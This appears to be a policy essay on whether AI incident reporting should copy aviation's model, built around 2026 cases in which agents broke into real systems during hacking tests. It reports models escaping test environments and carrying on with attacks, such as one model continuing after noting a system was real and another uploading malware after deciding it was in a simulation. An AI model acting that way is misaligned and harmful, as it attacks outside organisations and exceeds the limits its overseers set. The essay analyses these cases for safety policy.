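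It can be hard to tell whose agent caused an incident. Hugging Face knew that an automated attacker had broken in, but not who was running it. A digital label on each agent would help if the agent still carried it, as it might when it fills in the wrong government form. An agent that breaks in with stolen credentials might not carry its label, and investigators would then have to match network records from several companies, as they did in July.

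The federal practices already offer a starting list of data to preserve. The last recommendation would go further than the NTSB can, because it would have somebody check that the company had carried out its repairs. Those checks would require staff, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring companies to report incidents does not by itself give officials the ability to respond. The same problem arose with ASIAS when FAA inspectors could not use its results.

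### Should AI companies get a safe harbour?

A safe harbour would limit how authorities or courts could use an honest report against the company that made it. Hoefer explains that companies might want one because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report to show that the company had been careless. Such a report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which could also help other developers prevent a similar incident. Without protection, a company has an incentive to let its lawyers write the report and to include as little as the law allows.

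*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also discusses penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so a company would lose more by lying than by admitting a mistake.

The main objection to immunity is that AI companies have given the public little reason to grant it. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, thought lawmakers would find immunity hard to justify after so many agents had escaped from tests. Authorities also have little bargaining power when they depend on companies to volunteer evidence. Flores pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without waiting for the pilot's report, whereas the public learned of the AI incidents when companies chose to disclose them.

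Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record, where none exists now. That is a reason to have SAFE, but it doesn't address the objection to immunity.

A better answer is to copy both the protection in the pilots' scheme and its limits, such as the exclusion of accidents and the short deadline. A similar rule for AI could protect prompt reports of near misses and exclude anything that had harmed an outsider. It could also protect only the report itself, so that a victim could still sue using its own logs. OpenAI would have gained little from such a rule after the Hugging Face incident, but a company whose agent had tried and failed to leave a test could describe the attempt without supplying evidence for a lawsuit. Few victims would lose anything, because a near miss harms nobody.

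Flores's point about radar would still apply, because the FAA's waiver matters most to pilots who think a controller may have seen their mistake. An AI company gains little from a promise not to punish it for a failed escape if it expects nobody to find out. GovAI's proposal to test safe harbours on a small scale is sensible, but the test would probably fail unless outsiders could also inspect the company's logs.

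## Where does the comparison with aviation hold, and where does it fail?

People who want AI developers to copy aviation point to how much safer flying has become. That is a good reason only if five things are also true of AI:

- Failures at one company recur at others.
- Records can show what caused them.
- Other companies can use the lessons.
- Sharing the lessons does not create new danger.
- Some organisation has the skill to investigate and the power to act.

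Proposals for AI incident reporting predate the incidents of 2026. In 2023 the US National AI Advisory Committee recommended "adverse event reporting" for AI, and bills in Congress in 2024 proposed voluntary reporting to NIST, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The United States had adopted neither by July 2025. Supporters then had to rely mostly on examples from other industries, but the test incidents of 2026 provide evidence from AI.

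### Do failures recur across companies?

Irregular is a testing contractor in Tel Aviv with about 35 employees and few rivals, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. It builds simulated computer networks where AI developers test how well their models can hack. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

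In 2026, models from four developers broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. The developers had told their models that they had no internet access, but some of the test machines were online. Irregular had also given one fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. A few models attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for the target.

| Developer | What its models broke into | When the developer learned | When the public learned |
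|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Systems at three organisations, from April | 23–24 July, from its own logs | 30 July |
| OpenAI | A website with the fictional target's name | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Systems at one organisation | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Systems at three companies, in May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

Anthropic gives its dates in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI gives its own in a statement (2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) gives the date of Meta's disclosure. Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

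Irregular says all four companies' cases were the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that we therefore learn more from them about how developers manage a supplier than about four companies losing control of their models. That seems mostly right, so counting them as four independent failures would be misleading. But suppliers are also one of the main ways faults spread in aviation, as when titanium with falsified records reached both Boeing and Airbus.

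Other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given agents internet access to download tools. It found 19 events in which they went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another developer's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's agent had left where anyone could find it.

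After the first two companies' disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. By mid-September there was stronger evidence of one, because agents from several developers had crossed the limits of tests run by three organisations, for three different reasons. These were all hacking tests, though, so they don't show that other kinds of AI failure recur in the same way.

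### Would earlier sharing have helped?

If somebody had noticed Anthropic's first incident in April and told Irregular, Irregular could have cut the internet connection before Google's model broke into three companies in May. But Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the connection until late July, so a law requiring companies to share what they knew would have made no difference.

The response to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack is probably the best evidence so far that AI developers can learn from one another's incidents. OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July. Anthropic started searching its own test records on the 23rd, found all three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on the 27th. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Within eight days, OpenAI's announcement had led another company to discover a separate fault that affected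 OpenAI too.

After that, the information came out more slowly. On 7 August Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). A week later it published an account of what had gone wrong, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, where it said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". That claim is hard to reconcile with Google's silence until 18 September. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of making several break-ins sound like one.

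Irregular warned its customers, as European law requires suppliers of faulty aircraft parts to do. In aviation, a regulator could then have issued a public directive. AI reporting laws apply to developers, so Irregular and its customers largely decided what outsiders would hear. Irregular says it fixed the fault before the first disclosure, so the delay in disclosure probably did not cause more break-ins through its tests. But other testing companies had to wait to learn how widespread the problem was.

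### Can records show what caused a failure?

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Irregular says such cases usually occurred late in a test, after hundreds of steps. They were also hard to spot because an attack on a real company looks much like the attack the model is supposed to carry out on a fictional one.

The records revealed several causes, including the open connection and instructions that set no limits on where to look for the flag. They also showed that Anthropic's three models had responded differently:

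- **Claude Opus 4.7** obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four runs it wrote at some point that the system was real, but it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar said 2026.
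- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Models' written reasoning is not always reliable, but here it helped show which models had misread the situation and which one had carried on anyway.

The main weakness was that nobody had searched the logs for such incidents. The first one sat there for about three months, but once Anthropic looked, it found them in a day. Airlines with flight data monitoring avoid this problem by checking the data from every flight.

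### Do the lessons last long enough to be useful?

An airliner's design may stay in service for decades, with regulators approving significant changes, whereas AI developers can replace a model within weeks. Anthropic's incidents all happened between April and July, yet they involved three models. Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, but the differences between the models suggest that a finding about one may not apply to the next.

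*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that the length of task an agent can complete on its own is doubling roughly every four months. The NTSB usually takes at least a year to finish an investigation. If the trend continued, agents could complete tasks about eight times as long by the end of a one-year investigation.

But many useful lessons concern what surrounds the model, such as test setups and instructions, which change less than the model does. Irregular now plans to recheck fictional names before each run, in case someone has registered a matching website since the last one. It also wants to agree more clearly with its customers on how each test is set up. Anthropic thinks its models might never have gone online if the instructions had stated which systems were off limits. Any developer can adopt these measures when testing any model.

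Lessons about training are harder to transfer. If a company finds that a certain reward makes its model ignore limits, a rival that trains its models differently may not have the same problem, and neither company will want to describe its method in enough detail to find out.

AI investigators could also publish in stages, as crash investigators do when they issue urgent recommendations. Anthropic published its first account six days after finding the incidents, early enough for other developers to check their own tests.

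### Is it safe to share what went wrong?

A report that explains exactly how to get around a model's safeguards may let thousands of people try it the same day, whereas a report of a cracked wing fitting is of little use to someone who wants to bring down an aircraft.

Cybersecurity has dealt with this problem for years. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the company that can fix it and keeps the details private until a fix is available. OpenAI says it did this with the software flaw its agents had exploited to reach Hugging Face. Google did the same with a flaw that criminals planned to use in a mass attack, and the software's maker released a fix, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. This practice can also work for AI products. Outside researchers found three flaws in Google's Gemini products that could expose users' private data, and Google fixed them, according to the OECD's *Google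 Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025).

A leak becomes more likely as more organisations receive the details of a flaw. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking them before the repair is ready, independently of the others. With six recipients, as in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. With 120, roughly the membership of the alliance that proposed SAFE, it is about 70%. A large exchange should therefore give exploitable details only to the companies that need them to make repairs, and send everyone else a general warning.

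This approach works less well when there is no complete repair. A developer can update a model on its own servers for all its users at once, which is much faster than modifying a fleet of airliners, but it can't update copies people have already downloaded. And if a trick works on several companies' models, all of those companies need the details, even though they compete.

Companies can also use danger as an excuse for avoiding embarrassment. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, which is a good reason. Google had a weaker reason for not announcing its incidents, saying it didn't need to because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular had already fixed the fault, so a short notice would have created little risk.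 Gabriel Accascina's article for CircleID proposes that any exception to publishing lessons should be narrow, documented and temporary, and that the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

### Who has the skill and the power to act?

Some public bodies have much of the necessary skill. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both worked on the security of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says that in May 2025 AISI began testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using the company's products to make biological weapons.

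But they did this work in partnership with the company, which is different from having a legal right to its evidence after an incident. Skilled people can also lose control of a test, as AISI did that summer. It detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until six days later.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on access to evidence. The NTSB can obtain an airline's recorders without the airline's agreement. No AI investigator has yet shown that it can obtain evidence without the developer's agreement, although the European Commission's AI Office can fine developers.

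Even in aviation, safety advocates complain that national agencies have published too few accident reports to generate recommendations that could make flying safer, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). An AI incident investigator might also fail to publish anything useful.

### Incidents that nobody sees

An airline can't hide a crash, but the victim of an AI incident may not know that anything has happened. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Justin Philip Flores, the reader who replied to Accascina about radar, gave another example. An agent called ROME escaped from a training environment at the Chinese company Alibaba, and a firewall caught it. Staff assumed it was an ordinary security incident until they compared the firewall's records with the agent's. By his account,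 they described it only as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the media did not report it for months.

Defenders of the aviation analogy can reply that most of what aviation learns from is also invisible to the public. A pilot may misread an instruction without anyone outside the cockpit noticing. Aviation deals with this partly by collecting reports from many sources. The comparison of nine safety-critical industries gives the example of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife. FAA schemes capture an estimated 91% of these collisions. Air traffic staff supply only 7% of the reports, but they add information to another 7% that others submitted.

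A reporting system for AI incidents could similarly take reports from testing contractors, cloud companies and victims as well as developers. The public software library that hosted Mythos 5's malicious package removed it automatically, and its operators did not know that an AI model had written it. If they had reported the removal, an investigator could have compared the report with Anthropic's logs. Reports from others would still miss incidents that left no trace outside the developer, so someone independent would also need to inspect some of the developers' logs.

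### Harm that people disagree about

Accident investigators seldom have to argue about whether a crash happened, but even a break-in by an AI model can be disputed. Google said that Gemini had stopped each time it recognised a real company, and compared the incidents to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, disagreed, because the model had carried out real attacks outside its limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*. Cable has the better argument, because the companies Gemini broke into had not invited anyone to test their systems.

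Organisations also count incidents differently. Irregular describes one underlying issue, while Anthropic counts three incidents in six runs, each incident from a different fictional scenario. An automated monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases in a single AI-written entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). Anyone comparing companies by their number of incidents would first have to decide which counting method to use.

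Other harms are harder still to define. A chatbot might worsen somebody's depression over several months, and nobody could say which day the incident occurred. Pesticides are a better comparison than aircraft for such cases, because their harms can also be scattered and slow to appear. In the United States, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, farm workers and several government agencies contribute information about these harms. AI regulators could start with unauthorised access to outside systems, which is fairly easy to define, and use other reporting schemes for harms to health or civil rights.

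### Models with no single operator

The FAA knows who has registered each American aircraft, so it can send an order to every owner of a faulty aircraft model. When a developer lets people download an AI model, nobody has a complete list of the copies. Users can also retrain a copy and remove its built-in safeguards.

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control AI systems in use, and found that companies already sell the basic technology for 15 of them. Most work through a commercial provider, such as a cloud company. Retraining can defeat safeguards inside the model, but a cloud company's own controls may still work, though those controls don't affect a model that somebody runs on a home computer. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a technically advanced government that wanted to evade them.

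The best available option is to publish lessons that operators of these downloaded copies can use, even if nobody can make them report incidents. For example, a small company running a downloaded agent could still learn from a published report to block internet access during a test. Aviation-style reporting does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to misuse the agent will ignore the advice.

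### What would make a rival share?

Competition law and trade secrets give AI companies some reason to be careful about sharing information. Airlines face both problems and still pool data through a trusted intermediary. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from a warning that a test machine is online. An agreement to delay new models would be much more likely to worry competition authorities, even if the companies had safety in mind. The difference matters in practice because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026.

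Fear of legal trouble may be a bigger obstacle. If a person had broken into these companies, prosecutors might well have looked into it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not answer Martin's questions about lawsuits or contact with the police.

Developers also have reasons to disclose a fault before reporters do. Anthropic could explain that it had found the problem itself and that its newest model no longer had it. Google let reporters tell the story first and then had to defend its silence. A fault is harder to keep secret when a contractor and several rivals already know about it.

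The Irregular incidents were unusually easy to share, though, because each developer could attribute much of the problem to a supplier and every client benefited when Irregular fixed it. A developer that finds a fault in its own training method has more to lose by reporting it and may be the only one that knows. Voluntary exchanges will probably work better for faults in shared tools than for faults in a developer's own methods. Still, in September 2026 OpenAI published six previously unreported examples of its own models behaving contrary to its intentions, along with a new framework for reporting incidents.

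### What other industries offer

The comparison of nine industries covers nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It found that reporting schemes rarely succeed at both learning from failures and holding companies accountable, because fear of a fine discourages candid reports. It suggests a separate scheme for each purpose, much as aviation has confidential reports to NASA and compulsory reports to the FAA.

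Eight of the nine industries have reporting schemes beyond independent databases. AI's best-known public databases rely on volunteers, who often lack the technical details needed to explain a failure. The dam industry's directory also draws on records from federal programmes and from the engineers who work on dams, and AI databases could develop in a similar way.

The International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate incident reporting systems for nuclear power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities. AI incident reporting might similarly separate incidents in training and testing from those in products the public uses, because different people could act on each kind.

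Trout and colleagues prefer to rely heavily on insurers, who would share a database of incidents and encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. Many of the report's contributors work for insurers or brokers, and the lead author's company insures AI, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. They cite a precedent from medicine, the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues say these practices helped to sharply reduce deaths.

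Insurers have some of a regulator's power because they can refuse to cover careless companies. But near misses produce no claims, and past claims are a weaker guide to future risk when the technology changes every few months. Three developers also supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one fault could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers need help from government, and propose compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST modelled on NASA's reporting system for pilots. This would add to an aviation-style system more than replace it.

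### Is it too soon for compulsory reporting?

Some people think the 2026 incidents do not justify new rules. StartupCafe reported that some specialists considered the Irregular cases exaggerated, because the models had been told to find and exploit weaknesses in a realistic setting. President Trump rejected limits on AI development in September and said he was more worried about losing America's lead over China. But in October his task force called incident reporting a national security duty.

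A better argument for waiting is that the methods for investigating AI incidents are immature, and a badly drafted law could leave an office with many reports it can't analyse, as the Frontier Model Forum fears. Such a law could also lock today's incident categories in place just before agents start to fail in new ways.

This is a good argument against requiring companies to report every kind of AI harm at once. It is much weaker against a narrow duty to report an agent's unauthorised access to somebody else's systems, since a victim may have only weeks to save its own records. Even some people who generally oppose regulation now see a role for government. Dean Ball, a lead author of the Trump administration's AI policy plan, told Fortune (2026), "I don't like regulation", but said he thought it was needed for AI and cybersecurity. He was speaking generally, in May, two months before the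 attack on Hugging Face.
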